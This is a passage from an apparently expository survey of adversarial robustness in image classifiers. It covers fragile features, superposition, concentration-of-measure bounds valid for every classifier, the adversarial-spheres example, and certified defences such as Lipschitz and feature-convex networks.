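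On this account, a network uses fragile features because they reduce its error, and making the network more expressive does not change that. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different architectures can learn the same features from the same kind of data. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the evidence shows that features in adversarial examples help predict the labels of new natural images, so these features are not just accidents of one training set.

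Fragile features can make accuracy and robustness incompatible. Tsipras and co-authors construct a task in which the first input value usually equals the label, and each of the others is normally distributed around r or −r, depending on the label. Adding up the many weakly predictive values gives a more accurate classifier than using the first value alone, but an attacker who can shift each value by 2r can reverse their average. Yang and colleagues reply that their theorem does not apply to this task because its classes overlap, whereas the classes in standard image data sets are separated.

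*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) qualifies the account by distinguishing adversarial examples that manipulate fragile features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. It proposes a measure based on several networks to tell them apart, and it finds fragile features even in data sets that researchers had built to exclude them. The results of Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that a network can also create a fragile feature by averaging several robust ones, so a fragile feature in a trained network need not come directly from the data.

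*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects fragile features to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, and Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit this interference. The 2026 paper proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its fragile features and has fewer left to represent. On an artificial data set with known features, the network dropped exactly the fragile ones. Under this explanation, width may matter after all, since a wider layer has more room for the same features, although adversarial training reduces the interference without widening the layer.

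### Bounds that apply to every classifier

Some theorems apply to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that almost all points in a high-dimensional space tend to lie close to any set that fills a substantial part of the space.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) begins with inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions.

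1. Choose a class whose decision region covers at most half of the sphere. With two or more classes, there is always at least one.
2. The other regions together cover at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality, the set of points within a distance ε of them is at least as large as it would be if they formed an exact half-sphere.
3. In high dimension, nearly the whole sphere is within ε of a half-sphere. The share left over is at most about e^(−dε²/2).
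4. Every input of the chosen class outside this leftover part is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another label.
5. If the inputs of the class are nowhere more than V times as dense as evenly spread points, at most about Ve^(−dε²/2) of them are safe.

For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 0.02. If V is 1, at least 98 per cent of the class is misclassified or vulnerable to perturbations of length 0.1. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. The bound holds for any boundary shape and any number of pieces in each region. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) notes that similar results hold for balls and cubes.

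The bound is weak when V is large, and V is large for natural images because they fill a tiny share of the space of possible images. If the images of a class occupy one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the sphere, then V is at least 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 0.77, which is more than half the typical distance between random points. The theorem therefore does not rule out a very robust classifier for data this concentrated.

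Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generative model produces images from a list of random numbers called a latent vector, rather than assuming that images are spread out. If the latent vector follows a standard normal distribution and one label covers half of the probability, about 98 per cent of latent vectors lie within a distance of 2 of a vector with that label. This distance is short, since two random latent vectors with 100 entries are typically 14 apart. If the generator magnifies distances by at most L, moving to the nearby vector changes the image by at most 2L. They also prove that some perturbations transfer between accurate classifiers. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) derives bounds for every classifier under other measures of perturbation size.

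The bound also covers the classifier that always gives the true class. For that classifier, a perturbation that changes the output has also changed what the picture shows, so the result is not an adversarial example as defined here. A generator that is continuous over all latent vectors produces a connected set of images. Some path of generated images therefore leads from one class to another, so images of different classes cannot all be at least a fixed distance apart. The continuity assumption thus conflicts with the separation that Yang and colleagues infer from the data sets. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether the ambiguous images between classes count as natural inputs.

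Gilmer and colleagues' bound for concentric spheres constrains only classifiers that make some errors on natural inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) stresses this condition for bounds of this kind. But a classifier can separate the spheres without error. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, the spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, so a classifier that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 classifies every input correctly with a margin of 0.15.

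Learning such a classifier is harder. In high dimension, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. A nearest-neighbour classifier therefore tends to mislabel outer points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that a feature computed from the distances between data points gives a nearly perfect robust classifier, while adversarial training of standard networks is extremely difficult on this task in high dimension.

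Other lower bounds on any classifier's error under attack use optimal transport, which pairs inputs of different classes that an attacker could perturb into the same input. Yang and colleagues report that these bounds are zero for standard data sets and typical perturbation sizes. Like the distance measurements, this result describes a finite set of images.

Min and Vidal cite a proof by Pal and co-authors that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a small part of the input space. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) gives checkable conditions of this kind for mixtures of normally distributed clusters, and constructs a classifier with guaranteed margins for these mixtures. For more complicated data, it first uses an encoder network to map the inputs to such a mixture.

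### Classifiers that are robust by design

Restricting a classifier's expressivity can also make its robustness easier to guarantee. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its label cannot change until the input moves at least the difference between the two highest scores, divided by √2. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses such networks because this guarantee is easy to compute, while calculating the exact robustness of a general network is NP-hard.

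Feature-convex classifiers restrict the shape of a decision region. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), Pfrommer and colleagues designed them for tasks in which an attacker gains from only one kind of error. For example, a spammer wants a filter to accept spam and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. Pfrommer and colleagues call the class that needs protection the sensitive class.

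The classifier computes features φ(x) and then a convex function g of those features. It outputs the sensitive class when g(φ(x)) is positive and the other class otherwise, so the other class's region is convex in feature space. The certificate covers inputs outside this region.

A convex function never falls below its tangent plane. Starting from features z, g therefore stays positive for any move shorter than g(z)/‖∇g(z)‖. If φ magnifies distances by at most L, no perturbation of x shorter than

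g(φ(x)) / (L‖∇g(φ(x))‖)

can change the label. In the earlier section on curvature, a guarantee of this form needed a nearly flat F. Here it holds however sharply g curves, because a convex function can only curve upward from its tangent plane.

The "out of range" task suits this design. With φ(x) = x and g(x) = |x| − 1, the convex region is the normal range, and the sensitive class has two separate pieces. A reading of 1.7 gets a certified radius of 0.7, which is exactly its distance from the boundary. With g(x) = x² − 1, the decision regions are the same, but the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the boundary. A reading of 3 gets a radius of 8/6, or about 1.33, although the boundary is 2 away.

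Pfrommer and colleagues report that their certificates match or exceed the best existing ones when perturbation size is measured as the sum of absolute changes, and are competitive for the Euclidean and max norms. Each certificate takes little computation because it needs only one score and its gradient. Randomised smoothing, a common alternative, classifies many noisy copies of each input, and its certificate holds only with high probability. Bound propagation computes limits on the outputs of every layer.

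This certificate does not cover the other class, because a tangent plane gives no lower bound on the distance from a point inside a convex region to its edge. The designer also has to choose correctly which class gets the convex region. With φ(x) = x, the "out of range" task would be impossible if the two outer pieces had to form that region. A more flexible φ could help, but the certified radius shrinks if φ magnifies distances.

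The restriction does not seem to explain all the errors these classifiers make. Pfrommer and colleagues show theoretically that much better performance should be possible on natural images, such as CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, than their trained models achieved. They leave closing this gap and finding better feature maps to future work.
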